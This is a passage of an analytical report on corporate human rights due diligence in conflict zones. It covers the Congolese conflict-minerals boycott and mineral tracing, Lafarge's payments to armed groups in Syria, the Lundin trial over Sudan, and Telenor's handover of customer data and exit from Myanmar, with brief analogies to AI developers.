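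Rockmore and colleagues, like GAO, used the area of the mining ban to help decide which territories the Act had affected. Both sets of results therefore combine the effects of the Act, the ban and the boycott. Rockmore and colleagues found no jump in violence in 2014, when companies began to file. Disclosure itself probably did not cause the earlier rise, although the prospect of it helped cause the boycott.

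Baik and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of disclosure, because they compared conflict before and after 2014. Rockmore and colleagues object that nearly all of the data come from after the Act passed, so there is no proper "before" period. This is a good objection to using the data to measure the Act's whole effect. The year 2014 is a sensible starting point for measuring the effect of filing, but the preceding years include the boycott, so the improvement around 3T mines may only show that the trade was recovering.

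The boycott hurt many people who had nothing to do with the fighting. PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula cite a 2010 estimate that eight to ten million people in the DRC depended directly or indirectly on artisanal mining. Bloem found that the Act cut the number of workers at 3T mines by 42 to 51 per cent. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea linked the disruption to higher infant mortality in mining areas.

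Bloem suggests that violence rose because miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups. Parker and Vadheim offer another explanation, based on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to tax a mine for years has a reason to protect the miners, because it earns more if they keep working. Once the buyers and the tax income disappear, the group has less to lose by looting the village.

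Armed groups could also move to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the 3T minerals. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the reach of the American rule. Other groups found income in charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, according to a Cato Institute brief on Stoop and colleagues' study. UN experts estimated that M23 earned $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing.

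Even a well-designed rule might have done little to stop the war. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), an opinion piece, accuses campaigners of believing that the war had a simple cause and solution. Similarly, experts whom GAO interviewed said that minerals sustain the conflict but do not primarily drive it, and that land disputes, ethnic tensions, corruption and interference by neighbouring countries also matter. They did not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much. If they are right, the lack of improvement is weak evidence against due diligence, but the harm from the boycott still counts against how governments and companies introduced it.

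The boycott also shows what can go wrong when due diligence leaves out the conflict analysis that the UN now recommends. An electronics company in 2011 had little incentive to ask whether leaving would make matters worse, because the Act required it to report on Congolese minerals but not on the effects of no longer buying them. Unlike an oil or cement company with its own site in a war zone, it could leave by changing suppliers. An AI developer might leave as easily by closing accounts. Even a conflict analysis might not have been enough, because the damage came from many buyers leaving at once, and each company could reasonably have concluded that its own purchases were too small to matter.

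### Due diligence at the mines

PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula surveyed 104 mines producing 3T minerals and 1,054 nearby households in South Kivu and Maniema in late 2019 to measure the effect of due diligence separately from that of the boycott. They compared areas in the ITSCI programme with areas outside it that had similar geography, economic development and histories of conflict. Limiting the comparison to similar areas left 58 mines, grouped into 43 areas.

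Visits from the Congolese army in the previous six months were reported at 48 per cent of mines in areas without the ITSCI programme, against 20 per cent in areas with it. Soldiers had demanded illegal payments at 39 per cent of mines without the programme and 14 per cent with it, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Fewer army visits are an improvement because army units often extort money from miners. Civilian officials were also more active in areas with the programme, where 60 per cent of households said officials had provided services such as inspections or training, compared with 29 per cent elsewhere.

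Other conditions did not improve. People in ITSCI areas did not feel safer. Researchers recorded child labour at 33 per cent of mines in these areas and 37 per cent elsewhere, too small a difference to be meaningful. People reported illegal taxation by officials at 65 per cent of mines in both kinds of area.

The team could not test whether the programme drives out rebels, because almost none were active in areas with or without it. The team also had to leave out places with armed conflict between 2007 and 2011, because it found no comparable places without the programme. A company in the programme paid for the study, though the team designed it independently and promised to publish the data. The results are good evidence that due diligence can reduce extortion by soldiers in fairly calm areas, but they do not show that it works during a war.

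The Enough Project, a campaign group that defends the American law, found that armed groups and the army had left two-thirds of the 3T mines it surveyed. Its report, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and Conflict Minerals Reforms on Eastern Congo's Conflict*, drew on interviews with 220 people over five months. The US State Department similarly reported in 2017 that tracing had reduced armed groups' presence around 3T mines but had not reduced conflict around gold.

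These findings fit the household survey, but due diligence may not fully explain them. The Enough Project did not base its result on a comparison with similar mines outside the schemes. One expert told GAO that armed groups left some sites because industrial mining companies had moved in with strong security.

IPIS visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023. Armed groups, soldiers or armed criminals interfered at 35 per cent of the 3T sites and 55 per cent of the gold sites. Effective tracing could explain the difference, but gold would probably attract more armed groups than 3T minerals even without regulation, because it is more valuable and easier to smuggle.

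### False tags and smuggling

Tracing doesn't work if people can buy the tags. At most mines in the comparison areas, people told field researchers from PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula that their mine had obtained tags illegitimately from ITSCI mines. In parts of Maniema, the researchers heard that tags sold for 1,000 Congolese francs, less than one US dollar.

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness accused ITSCI of letting minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, pass as ore from approved mines in North and South Kivu. ITSCI had already acknowledged that mines outside the programme sometimes use its tags. It says it tracks tag fraud through its incident system and helps local authorities resolve the cases it verifies.

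Incident reports are evidence that a scheme is looking for problems, but they don't show how many it misses. GAO describes one tracing organization that reported 1,613 alleged incidents in one year, 159 of them serious enough to require immediate attention and possibly disengagement. So many reports could mean that the organization is good at finding problems or that problems are common. They cannot rebut Global Witness's main charge, because it concerns ore that passed through the system as clean.

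Gold is even harder to trace, because traders can easily melt it down and carry it across a border. The campaign group IMPACT estimated that exporting artisanal gold legally costs 12 or 19 per cent of its value, depending on the province. Traders therefore have a reason to smuggle gold even when no armed group is involved. In 2019 UN experts reported that most artisanal gold left the DRC illegally through neighbouring countries, usually on its way to Dubai.

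Fighting can stop the system from working at all. In December 2023 UN experts reported that due diligence for 3T minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered with mining. By June 2024 groups including M23 controlled the trade there, and smugglers were taking some of the ore to Rwanda. ITSCI depends on government agents to oversee the tagging and on inspectors who can reach the mines safely, and it cannot replace them when an armed group takes over.

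## What happened to oil and cement companies that operated in war zones?

Oil and cement companies' work in war zones has led to criminal trials, though not for poor due diligence. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge, a French cement maker, of financing terrorism in Syria. Lafarge has appealed. In February 2027 a Stockholm court will decide whether two former executives of Lundin Oil, a Swedish company, were complicit in war crimes in Sudan. Two companies in Colombia spent their first two years on community work and had much better results, but they dealt with very different armed groups.

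The oil and cement companies had workers and buildings close to the fighting, unlike the electronics makers that bought Congolese minerals, and had to decide who would protect them.

### The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights

An oil company in a war zone needs guards, and those available may be soldiers from one side of the war. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are the main standard for this problem. The American and British governments drew them up in 2000 with oil and mining companies and human rights groups. Governments, companies and non-governmental organizations still run the initiative together. Companies join by choice, and the principles are not law.

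A member company starts by assessing the risk of violence around its site, including the human rights record of the forces that would protect it. The company does not command soldiers or police, so it must rely on persuasion. It should tell the host government how it expects them to behave, ask the government to keep anyone credibly implicated in abuse away from the site, report allegations and press for an investigation. A company has more control over private guards because it pays them. It should screen and train them, limit them to defensive work and write these standards into their contracts.

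Each member company reports every year on what it has done and answers questions from other members. It can lose its membership if it stops reporting or makes no serious effort. The reviews depend heavily on what companies choose to say about themselves, and there is little independent evidence that guards at members' sites commit fewer abuses. Comparing members with other companies would not show whether membership reduces abuses, because the companies that join may have been more careful to begin with.

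The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that companies had no guidance equivalent to the Voluntary Principles for armed groups that fight the state. It suggested that companies adapt the principles when they have to deal with such groups. That would have been hard for Lafarge because Islamic State controlled the roads.

### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge acquired an unfinished cement plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2007 and opened it in 2010, a year before the civil war began. The plant cost about $680 million. Much of what is known about the next four years comes from the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the company.

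Other multinationals began leaving Syria in December 2011. By May 2012 the fighting had reached the area around Lafarge's plant. Kidnappers had taken some employees for ransom, a contractor had died at a checkpoint, and militants were regularly hijacking trucks. In June 2012 Lafarge evacuated its European employees and moved the subsidiary's foreign managers to Cairo, but its Syrian employees kept the plant running. The Working Group later wrote that a responsible exit must involve more than evacuating expatriates.

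That summer, Lafarge began negotiating with armed groups through intermediaries. It paid some of the groups monthly "donations" so that staff, suppliers and customers could pass their checkpoints. By November 2013 it was also paying Islamic State. An agreement from that month, on Islamic State letterhead, set a charge of 400 Syrian pounds, about $3.60, on each ton of cement that left the plant. Lafarge also bought fuel and volcanic ash from suppliers under Islamic State's control.

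American prosecutors estimated that Lafarge paid Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, another jihadist group, $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014. This included about $3.4 million for raw materials, $1.7 million in payments tied to cement sales, and $0.8 million in monthly donations. Lafarge's plant sold about $70 million of cement in that period. The company wanted protection from competition as well as safe passage. According to the US Department of Justice press release *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*, it offered Islamic State 750 pounds a ton and expected the group to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement in return. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco quoted an email in which executives discussed how to "share the cake" with the group.

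Executives tried to hide the arrangement by using personal email accounts and telling an intermediary that Lafarge's name should never appear on documents about it. Customers paid Islamic State directly, and Lafarge lowered its prices to reimburse them. Lafarge also sent sales reports to Islamic State so that the group could check that customers had paid in full.

### What heightened due diligence would have caught

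Lafarge made these payments after the Guiding Principles were in force but before the UN published its advice on heightened due diligence. The warning signs match those that a company following the later advice would look for.

| When | Warning sign | What the procedure calls for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | The UN human rights office declares that Syria is in a civil war, and multinationals start to leave | A conflict analysis and an exit plan |
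| May 2012 | Kidnappings, a death at a checkpoint and hijackings near the plant | Asking Syrian workers whether they can work safely |
| February to July 2013 | An intermediary's payment lists include a group identified only as the "ALRAQA People" | A map of the armed groups, showing who receives the money |
| March 2013 | The subsidiary's risk manager warns that al-Nusra has ties to al-Qaeda | An assessment of how the payments affect the war |
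| September 2013 | Lafarge's security committee notes that it is getting harder to operate without negotiating with terrorists | A decision on whether to stay |

Lafarge's managers had collected most of these facts themselves. Its head of security wrote in December 2012 that al-Nusra was on the American list of terrorist organizations. But they were slow to ask who was getting the money. The head of the Syrian subsidiary did not press the intermediary for names until July 2013, after the monthly total had more than doubled in two months. Prosecutors believe the "ALRAQA People" were al-Nusra.

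The managers also left out the company's possible effect on the war, which heightened due diligence considers and ordinary risk management does not. In May 2013 the head of the subsidiary said he wanted to stay open to prevent looting, keep trained staff, keep Turkish imports out and reassure lenders. He made staying conditional on no physical harm to employees or contractors, but he did not mention how the company's payments might affect the war.

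A conflict analysis would have raised that question, but it could not have forced Lafarge to leave, because the procedure sets no fixed threshold for doing so. Lafarge could also have made a respectable case for staying, since closing would have put Syrians out of work and might have let a militia take the plant. But leaving late also enriched Islamic State, which seized cement worth about $3.2 million when the company evacuated in September 2014. An orderly shutdown in 2012, with little cement left on site, would probably have given the group much less.

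### The American and French judgments

In October 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organizations. It was the US Department of Justice's first prosecution of a company for this crime. The total penalty of $777.78 million, a $90.78 million fine plus $687 million in forfeiture, was about eleven times the revenue from the cement sales. The companies also received three years' probation and had to report annually on their compliance programme.

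Prosecutors decided against appointing an independent monitor, partly because Holcim, the Swiss company that bought Lafarge in 2015, had replaced Lafarge's compliance programme with its own. Yet Holcim had not examined the Syrian business before or after the purchase, and Lafarge's executives had not told it about the payments. Even ordinary due diligence on a plant in Islamic State territory would have given Holcim reason to ask how the plant had stayed open.

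On 13 April 2026, the Paris Criminal Court found that Lafarge had paid nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to the armed groups Islamic State, al-Nusra and Ahrar al-Sham. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), an article on the news site Justice Info, reports that the court fined the company €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum under French law. Lafarge and four former executives must also jointly pay a €4.57 million fine for breaching international sanctions.

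Together, the French fines were only slightly larger than the payments. The prison sentences were a more serious punishment. Bruno Lafont, the former chairman and chief executive, received six years, and Christian Herrault, his former deputy in charge of operations in Syria, received five. Both went to jail immediately. The court sentenced Bruno Pescheux, a former head of the subsidiary, to five years and his successor, Frédéric Jolibois, to three years, two of them suspended. Intermediaries and security officers received between 18 months and seven years.

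The defendants argued that the armed groups had extorted the money. The court rejected this because Lafarge could have closed the plant and had gained commercially from the payments. It also rejected the claim that the company had stayed open for its workers' sake, and the presiding judge called the argument about their safety a "fallacious pretext". Syrian employees had described snipers, kidnappings and threats of dismissal if they did not come to work. Lafarge could have learned much of this in 2012 by asking them.

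In remarks quoted in ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026), the judge called the kind of financing Lafarge provided "essential" to Islamic State's control of Syria's natural resources. That is a strong claim about payments of €5.6 million, but the conviction did not depend on it. As the court read French law, prosecutors had to show only that the defendants knowingly paid a terrorist organization, not that they wanted to support an attack or that the money paid for one.

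*Jugement Lafarge* (2026), by lawyers at the French business law firm Gide, argues that this definition leaves almost nothing of the requirement to prove intent. The objection is reasonable for a shopkeeper who pays a militia because he has nowhere else to go. It is less persuasive for Lafarge, which had more than 1,600 production sites in about 61 countries and could have survived without this one.

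Lafarge and eight co-defendants, including Lafont, have appealed their convictions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

Lafarge was punished under terrorism-financing and sanctions law, and neither case required a court to decide whether its human rights due diligence had been adequate. These laws did little for the people Lafarge had put in danger. The Paris court refused to admit 190 former Syrian employees as civil parties, reasoning that terrorism financing harms the public interest and does not directly harm individuals. After the verdict, the employees said they had still received no compensation.

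A separate French investigation concerns complicity in crimes against humanity, which is closer to the harm people in Syria suffered. In 2020 the Working Group reported that an appeal court had rejected a preliminary charge and that the dispute was going to France's highest court. The investigation was still open in April 2026.

### Lundin in Sudan

Lundin Oil, now called Orrön Energy, signed a contract with Sudan's government in 1997 to look for oil in Block 5A, in the south of the country. The government was already fighting a civil war against southern rebels. Prosecutors charged Ian Lundin, the chief executive from 1998 to 2002, and Alexandre Schneiter, then a vice president, with complicity in war crimes between 1999 and 2003. Both deny the charges.

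Civil Rights Defenders' *The prosecution's closing arguments* (2026), a report by a human rights group that monitored the trial, sets out the case against them. After finding oil and suffering several security incidents, Lundin ordered a review of its protection. This led to an agreement in late 1998 that the Sudanese army would take over security, and government forces entered the block in May 1999. Prosecutors say that the army and allied militias then drove civilians out with bombers, helicopter gunships and ground attacks so that oil operations could continue. The Voluntary Principles did not yet exist. Even if they had, and Lundin had asked the soldiers to behave well, its request for protection could still have caused harm, because the army had to fight for the area before it could guard it.

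Swedish prosecutors had to prove much more than the French court required for terrorism financing. They had to show that an armed conflict existed, that government forces and militias committed war crimes connected to it, and that the two men intentionally contributed to those crimes through their control of the company. They argued only for "reckless intent", the lowest form of intent in Swedish criminal law, which means a person knows of a risk and is indifferent to whether the harm happens. When they brought the charges, prosecutors said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2021) that the executives made their demands while understanding, or not caring, that the army was waging war unlawfully.

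Lundin's own due diligence became evidence against its executives. Prosecutors pointed to risk assessments from before the 1997 contract to show that the executives knew what kind of government they were dealing with. An executive who had avoided commissioning assessments for self-protection would still have struggled to claim ignorance, because the prosecutors also relied on UN reports, journalism and security reports from Talisman, another oil company in the region, which exchanged information with Lundin.

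Lundin had poor information about conditions on the ground. Its staff depended on a security force controlled by the government, which limited where they could go and whom they could meet. Company witnesses said they had seen little violence, but prosecutors replied that this was weak evidence because staff saw only a few areas and were absent when operations stopped. Hearing from people on different sides, as the UN later advised, would have given the company a better chance of learning what was happening in the villages.

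The defendants blamed the violence mainly on fighting between tribes and described the army as neutral or as a peacekeeping force. Schneiter's lawyers presented him as a technical expert whose decisions had no proven direct link to the crimes, according to *Schneiter's defence*, a Justice Info report on the closing arguments. The defence also argued that the events were too old and too complex for a court to assess. Thirty-two plaintiffs testified. Some had been children during the attacks and mixed up dates or confused what they had seen with what others had told them. Prosecutors attributed this to trauma and to a culture with few written records, and said the plaintiffs' accounts matched the other evidence.

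The trial of Lundin and Schneiter began in September 2023 and ended on 28 May 2026. Prosecutors want prison sentences of ten years for Lundin and six for Schneiter. The court planned to give its judgment on 3 December 2026 but needed more time to write it. *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (Stockholms tingsrätt, 2026), a notice from the district court, sets the new date as 17 February 2027. In *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* (Johansson, 2026), defence lawyer Per E Samuelson said that anything other than full acquittal was unthinkable.

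Prosecutors also want the company to forfeit about 2.4 billion Swedish kronor in profits. The company disputes both the claim and the calculation (Orrön Energy, *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat*, 2023). The defence has submitted a bill of up to 800 million kronor (Andersen, *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, 2026). The court declined to hear the plaintiffs' claims in the criminal trial and told them they could sue separately, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the potential legal costs make this impossible for them.

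### Why the Colombian projects went better

The two Colombian companies also operated among armed groups. The Working Group based its account of them on case studies by CDA Collaborative Learning Projects, an American non-profit, and Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian foundation. The companies studied include ISAGEN, a power company that built a hydroelectric plant on the Amoyá River, and Tipiel, an engineering company.

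One obvious difference is that the Colombian companies built relationships before they had much equipment to protect, when they could still have changed their plans cheaply. Lafarge had already spent $680 million when the war started, and its managers kept bringing up the value of the plant. Lundin is a closer comparison to the Colombian companies because it chose to enter during a war. It could have spent two years talking to people in Block 5A before drilling. According to the prosecution, its safety staff knew that a local armed group did not want the army there but recommended military protection anyway.

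The Colombian companies relied for their safety on residents who had a stake in the projects, while Lundin relied on one side's army and Lafarge paid whoever held the checkpoints. Lundin and Lafarge therefore each gave an armed force a reason to want control of the area around their sites.

Community work might not have saved the other two projects. The Working Group recommends it especially where armed groups have close ties to local people, since residents can then influence them. Islamic State was probably much less open to persuasion by people living near Lafarge's plant. In Sudan, prosecutors say, the government depended on oil revenue to pay for the war, so the oil would have financed the army even if residents had welcomed Lundin. In both places, a careful company might have had to conclude that it should not operate at all.

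The law was also much clearer for Lafarge than for Lundin. Lafarge paid terrorist organizations, so the payments themselves were criminal. Lundin's partner was a government, and its executives' guilt depends on their connection to crimes that others committed. An AI developer that sells a model to a government at war would usually be closer to Lundin's position. It could also wait a long time to learn whether it had broken the law. The Stockholm court will rule more than 23 years after the last alleged crime.

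## How did telecoms companies handle surveillance, shutdowns and leaving?

Telecoms companies have usually obeyed orders from governments in conflict zones to hand over customer data or cut off service, and they have struggled to leave without endangering customers. The best-documented case is Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran a mobile network in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. Telenor refused to switch on equipment for live surveillance, but it complied with every army request for past customer records. It then sold the business, along with the records and the surveillance equipment. Norwegian police are investigating the company, and former customers are suing it.

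A phone network resembles a hosted AI model more than a mine or a cement plant does. People use it every day, so the company stays involved for as long as it provides the service. The company also collects data that can expose its customers, such as whom they called and where they were. An AI developer may store what its users typed, which can reveal even more. A government can order either company to hand over its data.

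Governments can threaten phone companies more easily than AI developers that serve a country from abroad, because phone companies have masts, data centres and employees in the country. For this reason, a Telenor-funded study of Myanmar's digital services treats data held by companies with a physical presence as particularly sensitive. AI developers without that presence have more room to refuse government demands.

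### Licences and interception laws

A mobile operator needs a government licence to use radio frequencies, and the licence normally requires it to obey the country's telecoms laws. If it refuses an order, the government can fine it, withdraw the licence or arrest its staff. Myanmar's 2013 telecoms law let a ministry order operators to suspend services, intercept communications or provide information in an emergency.

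Some orders are for historical data, the records an operator already holds of calls, locations and customers' identities. Others require "lawful interception", which lets the authorities listen to calls, read text messages and locate phones as people use them. The authorities may also order an operator to block websites or shut down the internet in a region.

These powers exist in democracies too, where police use them to solve crimes and find missing people. The difference is whether a court or another independent body can stop an abusive order. An operator in a country without such checks can ask for the order in writing, interpret it narrowly or object to it, but it has nobody to appeal to if the government insists.

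### Telenor's checks before the coup

Telenor won its licence in 2013, while Myanmar was moving away from military rule, and launched its network in September 2014. It eventually had 18 million customers. Telenor (2025) told Norway's national contact point that it had commissioned several outside assessments before entering Myanmar, including one from BSR, which concluded that the country was "on a positive trajectory" towards reform.

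Telenor identified interception as a human rights risk before it bid for the licence. It entered Myanmar on the understanding that the country would pass interception rules with proper safeguards, such as court orders. Myanmar never passed them, but Telenor still bought, installed and tested the interception equipment that the authorities required. By its own account, it never activated the equipment, and from 2018 European Union and Norwegian sanctions gave it another reason not to.

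The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) calls much of this early work commendable. Telenor commissioned several human rights assessments and lobbied for better laws. But the contact point had found in an earlier case that these assessments overlooked the risks to the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Telenor also never assessed what it would do if the army took full control, although the army had kept much of its power throughout the reforms.

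Official requests for historical data rose from 9 in 2014 to 70 in 2019 and 97 in 2020. Telenor rarely refused, even under a civilian government, and met 86 per cent of requests in 2019 and 94 per cent in 2020. In January 2021 the consultancy Article One warned that the authorities' demands had become more severe over the past year. The coup came within weeks, before Telenor could act on the report.

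### Customer data after the coup

Armed men entered Telenor's data centres at about two in the morning on 1 February 2021. By early March, a crisis committee had agreed on four priorities, which included the safety of staff but not of customers. The other three were keeping the network running, staying as transparent as possible and protecting the operations.

Telenor published the orders it received until 14 February, then stopped because further disclosure could have endangered its staff. It obeyed orders to block websites and social media. When the army cut off mobile internet, Telenor offered cheaper calls and text messages. It also warned people by text message about landmines around its masts.

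The authorities made 153 requests for historical data in 2021, and Telenor met 96 per cent of them. The contact point found that Telenor met every request after the coup, so the unmet requests presumably came in January. One request could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Telenor had handed over data on about 1,300 customers, nearly 500 of whom risked arrest as a result. Telenor did not dispute the figures when the contact point asked for comment.

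Open Society Justice Initiative's *Myanmar Customers Sue Telecoms Giant Telenor for Sharing Private Data of Dissidents* (2026), a press release from a group supporting the customers' lawsuit, describes two of these cases. On 31 October 2021 the army asked for the phone records of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. Telenor's staff in Myanmar judged that disclosure would probably lead to his arrest, but they complied after informing headquarters. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the army executed him in July 2022. The other customer, Aung Thu, was about to be released from prison when the army requested his data. Police re-arrested him at the prison gate, and he served two-thirds of a five-year sentence.

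These cases don't prove that Telenor's data caused the arrests. The army could also get information from banks, apps and informers, and the contact point did not investigate individual cases. The contact point thought Telenor's records could probably have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the army identify people. But for judging Telenor's due diligence, it matters more that its own staff predicted the harm and their prediction did not change the decision.

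### The sale

Telenor considered surrendering its licence, abandoning the network or selling the business. In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. It said the sale would preserve a network independent of the army.

By November it was public knowledge that the army would insist on a local majority owner. The eventual partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar company with close ties to the army. Telenor ran an integrity check on the company that covered human rights and sanctions, but still concluded that selling was its only option. It completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

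The contact point thought the change of owner should have led to a new, thorough human rights assessment. A partner close to the army would probably be more willing to help the military and less interested in protecting customers. Telenor gave the contact point a written human rights assessment, updated in November 2021, that covered abandonment and insolvency but not the sale Telenor had chosen. Telenor said it had assessed the sale too, but that sharing the documents would endanger people.

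The contract did not require the buyer, M1, to adopt any human rights policies or procedures. Telenor gave M1 a presentation on responsible business, and M1 said it aimed to continue the work. Such a requirement might have been hard to enforce against an owner under army pressure, but Telenor would have lost little by asking for one.

### Could Telenor have done anything else?

In its defence, Telenor says the interception order meant it could not keep operating without activating the equipment, which would have breached sanctions and exposed every customer to live surveillance. Refusing put staff at risk, and the army had already barred key foreign employees from leaving the country. Telenor also argues that the army would not have accepted the licence back and that abandoning the network could have led to reprisals. Only a sale came with guarantees that foreign staff could leave.

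Many campaigners wanted Telenor to delete its records before handing over the business. Telenor replied that its data centre was in an area under martial law and that employees caught deleting data could have faced execution without trial. Some records were on tapes. In a review of its exit, Telenor added that deletion would have taken a long time, that the army would probably have noticed and that someone could have recovered the data.

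The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch organization, represented 474 Myanmar civil society groups against Telenor. SOMO's *Complainants’ responses to NCP questions for final statement* (2025) accepts that Telenor may have had to leave but faults how it left. According to SOMO, Telenor could have sold the masts and other equipment without the customer records, or encrypted or anonymized the records first. It could also have warned customers about the data it held and worked with digital rights groups to train those most at risk. If none of this was possible, SOMO suggested, Telenor could have stayed in Myanmar without operating until it was allowed to delete the old data.

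Some of these proposals look unrealistic. Encrypting the records would have been about as dangerous as deleting them, and an army that demanded a working network was unlikely to let Telenor keep the network off. Warning customers was more practical, since Telenor was already texting them about landmines, and general advice on what phone records reveal would not have disclosed any particular request. The contact point found that Telenor did not tell customers how to protect themselves from misuse of these requests, before or after the coup. Telenor says it did teach customers digital skills, but the contact point considered those programmes too general.

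The contact point mainly criticised Telenor for putting its employees first in every case. It agreed that employees' lives matter greatly, but thought it unlikely that the danger to them always outweighed the danger to customers and ruled out any help for customers. It said Telenor should have weighed the two dangers as circumstances changed. Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put its workers' lives at direct risk.

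Telenor is right that it could not order a clerk in Yangon to defy soldiers, but that does not explain why it consulted none of the 474 groups, even though it held at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar in 2021. Telenor refused to allow interception, but conceded that its employees would probably have turned the equipment on if the army had threatened them.

Telenor's claim that the sale did not change the risk to customers' privacy is weaker because Telenor had already accepted, in a 2022 agreement with SOMO, that the risks became more serious once the army required local ownership.

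### The complaint to Norway's contact point

SOMO filed its complaint in July 2021, eight months before the sale went through. The contact point accepted it in September. In December the groups asked for an assurance that Telenor would not transfer customer data while the case was open, and the contact point left that request to the mediators. At Telenor's request, formal mediation was postponed until the company had completed its exit. It began in June 2022, after the customer data had been transferred.

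Mediation still produced some results. Telenor funded the study of digital risks in Myanmar, and both sides agreed to explore a fund to help people whose data put them in danger. The groups proposed that Telenor contribute $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, for uses including secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor wanted to limit the fund to raising awareness of digital risks. The talks collapsed in 2024.

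In its final statement of 11 December 2025, the contact point concluded that Telenor's due diligence did not match the severity and likelihood of the harm. It recommended that Telenor help design and finance the fund, but it named no sum and had no power to order payment. The complaint had taken more than four years. Telenor disagreed with several conclusions and said the contact point had overlooked critical facts because it would not consider confidential information. The contact point had refused evidence that it could not share with the other side. That rule is fair, but it meant the contact point did not have some of Telenor's risk assessments.

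The contact point found that Telenor had identified serious risks and reduced some of them, but had not done enough. It declined to decide whether the OECD Guidelines had strictly required an exit plan. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* presents the result more broadly, as confirming that Telenor failed to carry out due diligence.

### Courts and police

The dispute has since moved to court. In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit founded by exiles from Myanmar, filed a class action against Telenor in Norway over customer data linked to at least 1,253 phone numbers. It seeks about €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared. In September the district court allowed the case to proceed. The case covers everyone affected unless they opt out, according to B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til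 militærstyre* (2026).

Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) reported in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* that Telenor denies liability and has appealed against the decision to allow a class action. They put the total claim at 125 million Norwegian kroner. By then Telenor had admitted that it never refused the army's demands for data.

Police searched Telenor's headquarters on 15 September 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken* reports that police suspect the company of complicity in crimes against humanity, because it repeatedly gave customer data to a government that was committing widespread abuses. The charge is preliminary, and prosecutors have not indicted Telenor. No individual is a suspect. The investigation was still open in late November.

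The police also suspect Telenor of breaking sanctions law. They say the sale included sanctioned surveillance equipment and that Telenor did not get the foreign ministry's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). The sale may therefore have broken the same sanctions that Telenor gave as a reason for leaving. A company planning an exit needs to check whether it can legally transfer its equipment, as well as whether it can keep using it.

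The Norwegian state owns about 54 per cent of Telenor and had encouraged investment in Myanmar. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into Telenor's exit after the government declined to disclose its discussions with the company, according to Digi.no's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*.

### Ericsson in Iraq and MTN in Syria

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, had problems closer to Lafarge's. In February 2022 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published details of a leaked internal investigation into its business in Iraq. Ericsson's investigators had found that contractors had made payments to move equipment along routes that avoided official customs, at a time when Islamic State controlled some of those routes. They could not establish who received the money and did not find that any employee was directly involved in financing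 terrorism. After Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, some staff proposed suspending work, but managers refused.

The US Department of Justice punished Ericsson for breaking a bribery settlement. In 2019 the company agreed to pay American authorities more than $1 billion over bribery in countries other than Iraq, and to disclose evidence of further wrongdoing. Prosecutors later found that it had withheld information, including about Iraq. In March 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original bribery charges and paid another $206.7 million. As with Lafarge, no court ruled on the quality of its human rights due diligence.

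MTN, a South African operator, lost control of its Syrian business before it could leave. In August 2020 it announced that it would withdraw from the Middle East, and it planned to sell its 75 per cent stake in MTN Syria to the minority owner for about $65 million. In February 2021 a Damascus court put MTN Syria under a guardian linked to that minority owner. By the time MTN abandoned the business in August 2021, it had no say in who ran the network or held the customer records. It recorded a loss of about 4.7 billion rand.

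MTN's experience supports Telenor's argument that a government can dictate the terms of an exit. It also shows that announcing a departure before finding a buyer gives a hostile government time to intervene.

### The Global Network Initiative

Telenor was already a member of the Global Network Initiative, the main voluntary scheme for handling government demands. The initiative was founded in 2008 and brings together technology and telecoms companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Google and Microsoft were among the first members, and Telenor joined in 2017 with several other telecoms companies.

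Members commit to protecting free expression and privacy when governments demand data or censorship. They should assess the risks before entering a market, ask governments to put demands in writing and state the legal basis, and interpret those demands as narrowly as possible. They should also consider challenging unlawful demands, and should tell users about restrictions where the law allows.

An independent assessor periodically reviews each company's policies and examines how it handled a selection of real demands. The company chooses the assessor from those the Initiative has accredited, and it can withhold some information for legal reasons. The assessor reports to the Initiative's board, which includes companies and their critics. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time. The public gets a general report on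 the results but not the full assessments.

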